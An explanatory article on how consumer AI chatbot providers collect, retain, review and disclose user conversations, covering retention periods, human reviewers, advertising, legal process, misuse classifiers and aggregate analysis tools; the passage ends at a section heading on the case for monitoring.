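# Privacy in cloud and consumer AI services, and when providers disclose what users do

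## What an AI service records, and three meanings of a privacy expectation

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude mostly run on company servers, not on the user's phone or laptop. Whatever a user types goes to those servers, and the company that runs the service (the provider) normally keeps a copy. Privacy in AI services depends largely on how long the provider keeps that copy, which people and programs read it, and when the provider gives it to the police, a court or the other side in a lawsuit.

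Email hosts and search engines raised the same questions years earlier, and much of the law that now applies to chatbots developed around them. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and screens of five consumer chatbots and found that the new element is a mismatch between the interface and the policies. The interface feels personal and encourages people to confide symptoms, legal plans and family quarrels, while the provider reserves broad rights over the text in documents few users will read.

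### From the keyboard to the log

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, gives "how to escape an abusive relationship" as an example of a sensitive prompt. Suppose a woman types that into ChatGPT on her phone while signed in to a free account.

OpenAI has a fair amount of information about her before she sends a message. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the account details it collects: name, contact information, login credentials, date of birth and, for people who have paid for something, payment information and transaction history. If she has let the app connect to her contacts, OpenAI has also uploaded information from her address book, including entries for people who have never used the service.

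When she sends the question, her phone also transmits its internet address, its operating system and device identifiers, and the date and time of the request. OpenAI works out her general area from the internet address, and it gets a more precise location if she allows that. Because she is on the free tier, OpenAI also records which advertisements she views or engages with, and it may learn from advertisers what she has bought.

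The service also records the conversation itself. The prompt is what the user sends, including any attached file, photo or recording, and the output is what the model sends back. Google is more explicit than OpenAI about collecting outputs. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the text and images that Gemini generates, summaries of chats, "personalised insights", and information about the steps the model took, including its "thinking steps". The chat log is the stored record of prompts and outputs, with their times and the account they belong to.

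OpenAI says in its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT can save details that seem useful for later conversations, and that it stores these memories separately from the chat history. If ChatGPT has saved the fact that the woman is planning to leave her husband, deleting the chat does not necessarily delete that memory. To remove the fact, she has to delete both, along with any file or connected email that contains it. A newer version of the feature continually rewrites a broader summary of the user, using past chats and sometimes connected apps such as Gmail. She can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit some of the information ChatGPT can use.

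Such a summary can contain inferences about a person that the person never typed. A few questions about shelters, custody and opening a bank account would let a model infer a lot about the person asking. Christakis also counts safety signals (flags and classifier scores) as part of the data an interaction generates. Classifiers are programs that rate text for signs of misuse.

Providers sometimes make data less precise before storing it. Google broadens a person's location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before saving it with their Gemini activity. This doesn't change the text of the chat, so if someone asks for help "near me" and Gemini's reply names the town, the saved chat still includes the town's name.

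### What agents take in

An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Users of a plain chatbot more or less choose what to disclose, but an agent collects whatever data it comes across during a task, which may include other people's messages.

Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a briefing by Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. He said that agents connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private communications, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, and that users may not realise how much the agents can access.

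According to Google's notice, Gemini can take in call and message logs, contacts, the list of installed apps, and whatever is on the screen, depending on the features and permissions a person turns on. When it works in a remote browser (one that runs on Google's computers), it processes page content and the cookies that keep the user signed in to websites. When it operates Android apps, it takes screenshots, which can include anything visible in the app. In the Chrome browser, it may use page content that the user cannot see.

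OpenAI's current agent uses a browser on a separate computer in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, that browser does not access the tabs, history or saved passwords on the user's own device. The user types a password into a secure form, the model never sees it, and ChatGPT does not store it. But the signed-in session persists until it expires or the user clears it, so OpenAI's machine can stay logged in to someone's utility account between tasks. An earlier tool, since retired, kept a fuller record. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, it navigated websites by taking screenshots, which stayed in the conversation history, with a list of the pages visited, until the user deleted them.

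Data also leaves an AI service when a user connects it to a third-party service. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes changes effective July 8, 2026 that spell out what the company shares with the third party and what it receives in return while Claude carries out a task. The third party then holds its own copy of the shared data under its own rules.

An AI agent can access data without creating a lasting record of it. O'Shaughnessy also pointed out that a government can obtain agent data only if the company collected it, kept it, and stored it linked to a particular user. Companies make these product design decisions differently.

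### Why encryption leaves the provider able to read

Encryption in transit scrambles text between the phone and the server, so whoever runs a café's wifi cannot read it. Encryption on disk scrambles the stored files, so a thief who steals a drive cannot read them. Neither hides anything from a provider that holds the keys, as providers of ordinary chatbot services do.

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people talking can decrypt the messages. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why this approach is hard to apply to AI. It worked for messages and backups because no server needed to process them. Most phones can't run a large AI model, so the work moves to a remote machine, which has to process the text unencrypted. The chatbot's provider is therefore at the receiving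 end of the conversation, where a friend's phone would be in a messaging app.

In a post about its dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI listed among its long-term plans encryption on the user's own device that would make conversations inaccessible to everyone else, "even OpenAI". The plan suggests that OpenAI can currently access those conversations. Google tells users that it does not end-to-end encrypt messages they write and send with the Gemini app.

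### Four settings

The same model can reach people through quite different arrangements, and much of what follows turns on which one they are using.

Consumer apps are the accounts, free or paid, that individuals open for themselves. Anthropic, for example, applies its consumer privacy policy to its Free, Pro and Max plans.

Business accounts belong to the employer or other organisation that signed the contract for them. OpenAI does not by default train its models on content from these accounts, but the organisation's administrators may access and control a member's account, including its conversations. OpenAI may also tell an organisation that someone has opened a personal account with one of its email addresses.

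Programming interfaces, or APIs, let a customer's own software send prompts to the model. Contracts with these customers, not OpenAI's consumer privacy policy, cover the content OpenAI processes for them. A patient who talks to a clinic's assistant may be using such a system without knowing it, and the clinic and the model provider may each keep a log. Customers can also buy access through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, which involves another company, and what each company keeps then depends on the service and the contract.

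Finally, a customer can rent computing power and run its own copy of a model, usually one its developer has published for download. No AI provider receives the prompts, and any chat log is the customer's own. The owner of the machines still has billing and network records, and may be able to look inside a running machine, depending on the hardware.

### Content, non-content data and legal process

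US law divides records into content, which is what someone said, and non-content data, such as the name on the account, payment details, internet addresses and login times. Federal law defines a communication's contents to include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning of that communication". The Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute on when providers may and must disclose users' records, uses that definition.

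Prompts, outputs and uploaded files are fairly clearly content. A saved memory that restates what the user said seems to be content too. A classifier's score is harder to place. A provider might file it with account data, but a label such as "domestic violence" reveals what the conversation was about. Disclosing non-content data can also cause harm. If the woman in the example logs in from a shelter, the internet address alone could help someone find her.

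The class of record matters because the government must meet a higher legal standard to compel disclosure of some records than others. The three main forms of legal process, from easiest to hardest to obtain, are subpoenas, court orders and search warrants. A subpoena is a written demand for relevant records that a prosecutor, an agency or a lawyer in a civil case can usually issue without a judge's prior approval. A court order must come from a judge, and to get one under the Stored Communications Act, the government must present specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. To get a search warrant, the police must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to think they will find evidence of a crime, and describe specifically what they want to search.

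### Three meanings of "privacy expectation"

People use "privacy expectation" to mean what users believe, what providers promise in their terms, or what courts accept as reasonable. When they argue about chatbot privacy, they often switch from one meaning to another.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* provides the most useful recent figures on what people believe about AI chat privacy. The search company surveyed 1,944 US adults online between June 17 and 27, 2026. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, and 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo also tested respondents on six basic facts about how providers store, review and disclose chats, including that employers can get into work accounts and that a provider's staff can review conversations. Forty-three percent of respondents knew none of the six, as did about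 a third of those who described themselves as active AI users.

People confided in chatbots despite their lack of knowledge. Of those who use AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. They may still have told someone else, since many people tell a friend what they keep from a parent.

DuckDuckGo promotes a rival chatbot as private, so it has an interest in these results. It drew the sample from a commercial online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region, and did not weight the answers. The 25% also includes people who do not use AI. These are reasons for some caution about the exact percentages, but the gap is wide enough that an error of a few points would hardly matter.

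Despite this gap, most people seem to understand that their chats are sensitive. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, though many had discussed health, money or legal problems with ChatGPT. Most people lack a clear idea of who can access that data.

The second meaning, what the provider promises, is easier to establish because it is in writing. Much of the text consists of permissions the company gives itself. OpenAI states that it may monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse, and that it may share personal data with authorities if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law. Google asks Gemini users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see.

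The third meaning comes from US constitutional law. If a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy" in something, the government generally needs a warrant to search it. EFF, an advocacy group, argues that chat logs qualify, just as emails do, but its argument is not a court ruling. The rule restrains only the government, so it does not stop a provider or an employer from reading what their contracts let them read.

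Suppose the woman asks her question again in a temporary chat on Gemini. She may well believe that the conversation vanishes when she closes it. Under its terms, however, Google keeps temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours and may use them, with the help of human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. If the police ask for the chat on the second day, neither her belief nor Google's terms settles whether they need a warrant. EFF would say they do. A court that agreed could turn the police away, but a Google reviewer might already have read the chat.

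## How long conversations are kept, and who reads them in ordinary use

Chatbot providers usually keep conversations for longer than 72 hours. Google keeps an ordinary Gemini chat for 18 months unless the user picks another period. OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, archived or not, until the user deletes it, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

Feedback often has separate rules. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training gives one ChatGPT answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on that entire conversation, though the opt-out still covers chats the user hasn't rated.

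The table below compares six companies' consumer rules, mostly using their own pages, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Microsoft's Copilot privacy FAQ, and a 2025 consumer FAQ from xAI (now trading as SpaceXAI). Meta does not appear to publish a fixed retention period for ordinary Meta AI chats. Its row uses Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) for training and The Decoder's *Meta AI gets a private mode where no conversation data is stored* for the private mode. The figure for Claude's incognito chats is less reliable than the rest because it comes from TechYes' *Meta ai incognito chats* (2026), apparently a repost of a news article. A dash means the company does not appear to publish a separate rule on that point.

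| Service | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes | Temporary or private mode | Training, and how to refuse | Feedback | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; no training | Yes, unless the user opts out in Data Controls | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Security, legal duties, chats already de-identified |
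| Claude (Anthropic) | As long as "reasonably necessary"; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | No training; at least 30 days, per TechYes | Only if the user allows it in Privacy Settings | 5 years | Flagged chats up to 2 years, their scores up to 7; law and disputes |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that reviewers have seen stay up to 3 years | 72 hours; no training | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Up to 3 years once reviewed | Security, fraud and abuse prevention, legal duties |
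| Copilot (Microsoft) | 18 months | — | — | Yes in most countries, unless the user opts out in settings | — | Abuse prevention |
| Meta AI | — | No use in future training, per Axios | No copy on Meta's servers, per The Decoder | Yes; in 2024 only users in Brazil and Europe could refuse | — | — |
| Grok (xAI) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; no training | Yes, unless the user turns off "Improve the model" | May train on it, even after an opt-out | Safety, security, legal duties, chats already de-identified |

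Thirty days is a fairly common deadline for deletion. In August 2026, ConductAtlas, a tracker that copies clauses from companies' terms and groups them by type, still listed xAI's promise to delete within 30 days. It also listed a similar clause from Fireworks AI, which only "aims" to meet that deadline. According to ConductAtlas, the translation company DeepL allows itself 90 days after a contract ends to delete content a customer asked it to store.

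Deleting a chat often leaves related records behind. If the woman from the earlier example uploaded a copy of her lease and ChatGPT saved it to her file library, deleting the conversation would not delete that copy. On Gemini, clearing her activity does not delete what YouTube or Google Wallet saved under their own policies, and Google keeps some data, such as how often she uses Gemini, until she closes her Google account.

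Users have little way to check whether providers keep their promises about these retention periods. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding assistant, was uploading customers' entire code repositories to company storage. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, the chief executive, promised that the company would delete everything users had uploaded until then. Axios noted that it was still unclear how long SpaceXAI had stored the data, whether anyone had looked at it, and how customers could confirm the deletion.

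### One conversation under Anthropic's rules

The same chat can be kept for a month or for most of a decade, depending on settings and on how a classifier labels it. Anthropic publishes more of these retention periods than its rivals do, and its help page still listed them all in July 2026.

Suppose the woman asks Claude how to leave her husband on March 1, 2026, and deletes the chat on April 1. If she has refused training and no system has flagged the conversation, it disappears from her history immediately, and Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage by May 1. If she hadn't deleted the chat, Anthropic would have kept it, since it sets no expiry date for saved chats.

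If she has allowed training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy in its training pipelines for up to five years, until about March 2031. De-identifying removes details that tie the text to a person, but a chat that mentions a small town, a husband's job and a child's school may still identify her without her name. Deleting the chat on April 1 keeps it out of future model training. Anthropic does not say whether the copy is then removed from the pipeline or stays there unused.

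The five-year period applies only to chats that a user starts or resumes after turning the training setting on. If a user turns it on in June and then asks another question in an old conversation, the longer period covers that conversation too. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in the autumn of 2025. Its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) told existing users that after October 8 they would have to make a choice to keep using Claude.

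If Anthropic's automated systems flag the chat as breaking its usage policy, perhaps because she asked how to get into her husband's phone, the company keeps the prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Deleting the chat apparently does not shorten either period. The text could last until about March 2028 and the scores until about March 2033. For the five years in between, Anthropic would hold scores for a conversation it no longer had, and nobody could check whether they were fair.

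If a user clicks thumbs-down because Claude gave her a shelter phone number that no longer works, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. If she had used an incognito chat, Anthropic would not train on it even with the training setting on. A legal demand can override retention periods like this one, as a court order did for the deleted ChatGPT conversations discussed in OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands*.

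### Why deletion does not undo training

Anthropic tells users that a deleted chat remains part of any training run already under way and any model already trained. During training, a program feeds text to the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts the model's weights to bring the two closer. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the model produces. A chat's influence is a tiny change spread across weights that millions of other texts also changed, so the trained model has no separate file for that chat to delete. The sure way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it.

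Training a model on a chat does not necessarily preserve the chat in a recognisable form. Microsoft says it trains its models to learn general relationships in language, "not to memorize specific conversations", and removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data before training. It also tests its models and builds filters to stop them from inadvertently reproducing training data, which suggests that this can happen. The risk is probably small for a one-off private chat, but users cannot measure it.

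At OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, opting out of training applies only to new conversations. Anthropic also stops using earlier chats for future training. Google's Gemini settings do not control whether it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

Microsoft does not train on the chats of people who use Copilot without signing in. But people who use Grok without an account lose the option to refuse training in some regions, though not in the EU or UK.

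### The people who read ordinary chats

AI companies pay people to read users' chats and judge their models' answers, even when nothing has gone wrong. At Google, trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, look at "a subset" of Gemini chats. They mark responses that are poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside provider, but the chat itself may still contain identifying details, such as the user's full name.

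OpenAI lists four reasons its authorised staff and service providers may open a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve model performance. Opting out of training removes only the fourth reason. OpenAI also sends selected portions of content to outside firms for data annotation (labelling text so that a model can learn from it). The company limits access to people who need it for their work and logs every access.

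Microsoft does not let users opt out of human review, saying it must be able to investigate suspected breaches of its rules. It also brings in outside research organisations, which may read Copilot logs to study, for example, how people search for extremist content. At xAI, a limited number of authorised personnel may review Grok conversations for purposes that include improving the model. A team at Meta reviews stored voice recordings and transcripts from Meta AI on its Quest headsets. Meta changes the pitch of each recording so that reviewers do not hear the speaker's real voice.

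Turning off training, or using a temporary chat, therefore removes one group of readers. It does not remove the people who investigate flagged conversations.

Vendors also handle personal data. OpenAI's US privacy policy lists companies that provide hosting, customer service, web analytics, payment processing and age checks, among others, all acting on OpenAI's instructions. Most of this work is routine, and much of it is automated storage of text that no employee opens, but each vendor is another company that may hold a copy.

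### Advertising and marketing partners

A provider can use a chat to choose which ads it shows, or it can share information about the user with another company. People tend to object to both together, though a provider can choose ads without sending the conversation to anyone else.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and internally targeted $2.4 billion in ad revenue for the year, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). The ads appear on its Free and Go plans, and OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers. It does share some data with social networks and ad platforms to promote its own products elsewhere. OpenAI describes this data as browser or device identifiers, internet addresses, facts such as whether someone signed up for the free tier, and hashed email addresses or phone numbers.

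A hash turns an email address into a string of letters and digits that nobody can easily read back. But the same address always produces the same string, so a social network that already has a user's address can hash it the same way, find the match and learn that this person uses ChatGPT. OpenAI says the identifiers do not show a person's "real life identity", which is true of the string alone, but a recipient can identify the person by matching it to an address it already has. Users can turn off this sharing under Marketing Privacy in their settings.

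Meta uses chats more directly. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), written for a project that archives companies' terms, compares Facebook's revised privacy policy with the previous version. The revision extended the policy to prompts and responses and allowed Meta to use them to personalise content and ads across its products. PolitiFact gives the example of someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking and might then see ads for hiking boots. Meta says it designed the system to keep conversations about religious views, sexual orientation and racial or ethnic origin out of its ads.

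Microsoft may use Copilot conversation history for ads if the user has left both personalisation and personalised ads on. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and promises to tell users clearly if that changes.

### Work accounts

At work, the most likely reader is the employer. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can open members' conversations and set how long the whole workspace keeps chats. On the Enterprise plan, the employer's compliance software can also retrieve files that an employee has saved to the library. Once the employee deletes a file, the software can no longer retrieve it, but OpenAI may keep it in backups for up to 30 more days.

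Microsoft does not train Copilot on the chats of people who sign in with an organisation's account, and OpenAI has a similar policy. A work account therefore gives a person more privacy from the AI company but less from their employer. That is a good trade-off for drafting a sales report, but a personal account on a personal device is usually safer for asking about a divorce or how to report a manager.

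### Lawsuits over who sees the chats

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of chats without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about how private their conversations were.

In October 2026, OpenAI's help page disclosed that outside providers may see content and warned people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review. But that page cannot show what a user agreed to a year earlier. Much may depend on which wording each plaintiff saw, and on whether an ordinary reader would understand from "trusted service providers" that a contractor might read her chat.

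In an earlier suit, a ChatGPT user claims that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to the advertising companies Meta and Google. In August 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff of the federal court for the Southern District of California to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's central argument: "All of plaintiff's claims are barred because she consented". OpenAI says its terms of use and privacy policy expressly told her that it might disclose information about her use of ChatGPT, including her prompts, to third parties.

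OpenAI's defence is that users gave permission. In making it, OpenAI does not admit sending anyone's prompts to Meta or Google, and the judge had not ruled when MediaPost reported the filing. Still, the defence fits poorly with OpenAI's help page on marketing, where the company tells users that it does not share their conversations with its marketing partners. The two statements are compatible, since a prompt can go to a hosting company without going to an ad network. But a user who read both would reasonably conclude that her prompts did not go to ad networks, and the lawsuit is about alleged disclosure to those networks. Christakis also found a mismatch between chatbots' interfaces and their policies, so consent on paper is weak evidence of what users understood.

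A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action accusing Google of using Gemini to secretly track the private communications of people who use its email, chat and video services. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs had not given enough specifics about what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced. The judge allowed them to amend the complaint, so the ruling leaves open whether the alleged practice would be lawful.

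### Shared links and public feeds

Users also publish their own chats, sometimes without realising it. Most chatbots have a share button that creates a web page with a copy of the conversation. Anyone with the link can read the page without a password, and a search engine may index it if the link appears somewhere public. According to The Decoder, Google and OpenAI both drew criticism after chats that users had inadvertently exposed turned up in Google search results. Google's case dates from September 2023, when its chatbot was still called Bard, and OpenAI's from the summer of 2025.

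By May 2025, xAI was warning Grok users that a search engine might index a link they posted on social media. It also gave them a page where they can see all their shared links and revoke them. Revoking a link closes the shared page but doesn't remove copies that other people have saved.

A public feed carries a similar risk, because the private chat and the publishing tool are in one app. Meta's AI app includes Vibes, where people post AI-generated media, and Meta gives separate instructions for removing public posts and for deleting chats. Removing a post from the feed leaves the media in the app, where the user has to delete it separately.

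Users can build small apps in Gemini's Canvas feature and share them. An app's creator can see the data other people enter and save it elsewhere. Anyone with the public link can view and edit the data saved with the app. A budgeting tool made by a stranger may look like part of Gemini, even though the stranger can read the figures people enter in it.

### What European data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a specific purpose and a legal basis for each use of personal data, and to keep the data no longer than that purpose needs. It also gives people the right to see their data, correct it, have it erased and object to some uses. The UK has a very similar law.

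The effect shows in the differences between OpenAI's US and European policies. The US version of May 2026 says that people "may have" such rights depending on where they live. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) states the rights outright and gives a legal basis for each purpose. OpenAI processes a prompt to answer it because its contract with the user requires that. In Europe it personalises ads only with consent, while American users get a setting they can change. The European version also omits the marketing partners that the US version lists as recipients.

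OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent for training. This basis lets a company use data without asking first, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh its reasons. Google uses the same basis to improve its models with Gemini chats, but it asks for consent before using audio and Live recordings that way. Europeans can object to processing on this basis, so training is allowed for them too until they act to stop it. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on people's exchanges with Meta AI in the EU, and the objection it described covered their public data.

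Retention periods hardly differ between Europe and the United States. In both places, OpenAI promises to erase deleted chats within 30 days, with the same exceptions for security, legal duties and banned accounts. It also keeps a record of each erasure request to prove that it complied. A European who thinks OpenAI has kept a chat too long can complain to a data protection authority, which can ask the company to justify the delay. Erasure is harder to apply to chats used for training. The 30-day promise does not cover chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account for model improvement, and the company may be unable to find a user's conversation among them even if it wants to honour an erasure request.

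## How providers monitor for misuse, and what that costs in privacy

Opting out of training does not turn off misuse monitoring, in which automated systems and people check users' activity for breaches of the provider's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described this process in enough detail to trace a message from the first scan to a possible ban.

Suppose the woman from the earlier example writes to ChatGPT, "Some nights I want to kill him." She is frightened and worn out and wants to tell someone, but she has no plan to hurt her husband. OpenAI has to distinguish her message from an identical one sent by someone who has just bought a gun.

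### The automated scan

Software reads a user's message first. OpenAI's automated tools check prompts, outputs and uploads, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A safety document from OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of harm. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that these classifiers are Claude models that the company has given special instructions or trained further for the task.

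A classifier typically scores a message, for example from 0 to 1, on how closely it resembles known violations. The provider picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. If the threshold for violence were 0.8, the system would flag a message that scored 0.84, but that score would not mean the sender had an 84% chance of hurting anyone.

Anthropic also runs a more exact check for images of child sexual abuse. It computes a hash of each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images, so a match needs little interpretation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown images produced 2,018.

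Nobody has read the woman's chat at this point. The provider has the chat, a score it doesn't share with her, and perhaps a flag. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for longer.

A flag can still change the answer a user gets. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt (text that guides the model's replies) mid-conversation, or in a few cases stop Claude from replying at all. Users may not realise that added instructions have steered an answer. In June 2026, after complaints from AI researchers, Anthropic agreed to make one hidden safeguard visible, which applied to requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic flagged such a request to its Fable 5 model, the user would now see it pass to another model, Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for the refusal.

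The threshold also varies between users, so a sentence allowed on one account could be blocked on another. According to *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic can temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules, and it removes the stricter filter after a period with few or no violations.

### Looking beyond one message

A single message is often ambiguous, so providers also look for patterns. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations. The company's detection tools include reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

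Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to look for harmful hacking and to monitor Claude's use of computers. Software summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. For example, someone who requests 400 political posts in the voices of 400 different voters may be running an influence operation, even though a single request for a political post would be unremarkable.

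This kind of check can include chats that raised no concern when the user wrote them. It also creates new records in the form of summaries. The user is not notified of the check or the summaries.

### Human review

OpenAI's descriptions differ slightly on how many flagged chats its staff read. Its community safety post says that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation, while *Transparency & content moderation* says only that its team "may review flagged content". The second is probably closer to practice, given how many conversations ChatGPT handles.

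A reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. In the woman's case, that could include her questions about shelters and custody. Those questions make an innocent explanation for her message more likely, but a stranger has to read them to see that. OpenAI requires its reviewers to work in secure systems and keep what they read confidential.

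The reviewer can conclude that the user has broken the rules or may carry out violence, send the case for closer examination, or dismiss it. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI does not promise to tell users when someone has opened their chats and found nothing wrong, so the woman would probably never know.

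### Warnings, bans and appeals

When OpenAI detects a problem, it typically warns the user or blocks the model's response. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat. OpenAI says it bans accounts for egregious behaviour only "in a very limited set of circumstances", and in some of the most serious cases it considers referring the matter to the police.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced intermediate steps. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

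Business developers get a more gradual process. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 through the API, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. It cuts off the organisation's access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

A user who loses an account may not learn why. OpenAI says it "may" notify people with details and reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals, and Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

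Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Many of these bans may have been unrelated to dangerous behaviour, since Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts from countries it does not serve. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. In the previous six months, it had reversed 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. Neither percentage is the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appeal.

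Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says the company may also use flagged chats to improve its safety models and for safety research. This applies even to incognito chats, which it otherwise does not use to improve its models.

### Why most alarms are false

When a harm is very rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. The following figures are hypothetical.

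Suppose people have one billion conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of them show real plans for violence. A classifier that catches 90% of the real plans and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the other conversations would flag 90 real plans and about 100,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct, because harmless conversations far outnumber real plans.

Human reviewers then read all the flagged chats. Suppose they escalate 80% of the real plans and 0.5% of the false alarms. That leaves 72 real cases and 500 false ones, so about seven in eight of the people still under suspicion have no violent plan. The classifier also missed ten real plans and the reviewers dismissed 18, for a total of 28.

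The provider can move the classifier's threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The table adds two invented settings to the example, on the assumption that the reviewers are equally accurate at every setting.

| Threshold | Real plans flagged, out of 100 | Harmless chats flagged | Real plans left after review | False cases left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95 | 500,000 | 76 | 2,500 |
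| Original | 90 | 100,000 | 72 | 500 |
| Higher | 70 | 10,000 | 56 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold finds four more real plans, but reviewers read another 400,000 harmless conversations and wrongly pass on another 2,000. In practice, reviewers would probably become less accurate, since they would have five times as many conversations to read. With the higher threshold, more than half of the remaining cases are real, but 16 more plans go unnoticed than at the original setting.

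A second automated check could filter flagged chats before people read them. If it kept 90% of the real plans flagged at the original threshold and only 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive 81 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. They would read about 99% fewer harmless chats, but the system would miss nine more real plans. This works well only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two similar models may both mistake the same crime novel for a real plan.

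Real providers do not publish the figures needed to repeat this calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters make both kinds of error but gives no rates. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but has not said how many involved a real threat.

### Studying chats in aggregate

Providers also want to know how people use their models in general, partly to find kinds of misuse that nobody has built a classifier for yet. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, groups conversations by topic so that staff can study usage without seeing individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described the method in *Clio* (2024).

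Clio first uses a model to write a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A model writes a title and description for each group and sorts the groups under broader headings. Clio removes groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and another model checks the rest for private information.

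An analyst might then see a group called "advice on leaving an abusive partner" and its size, but not the woman's message. The minimum number of accounts matters because one person sending many messages could otherwise fill a group alone. If the minimum were 500 accounts, a group of 12 people asking about the same small-town shelter would not appear.

To test Clio, the researchers generated almost 20,000 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. They also had a model rate how much private information remained after each stage, and found that very little reached the final descriptions. The results are encouraging, but real conversations are messier than artificial ones, and a model that misses a private detail when writing a summary may miss it again when grading one.

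A summary might still include a rare diagnosis or an unusual job title. Even a group that identifies no individual can reveal, for example, that many employees of one company are asking about layoffs. Clio does not offer the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results to limit what they can reveal about any one person. Anthropic also still holds the original chats, and although Clio hides them from the analyst, a reviewer following up a flag can open them.

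### The case for monitoring

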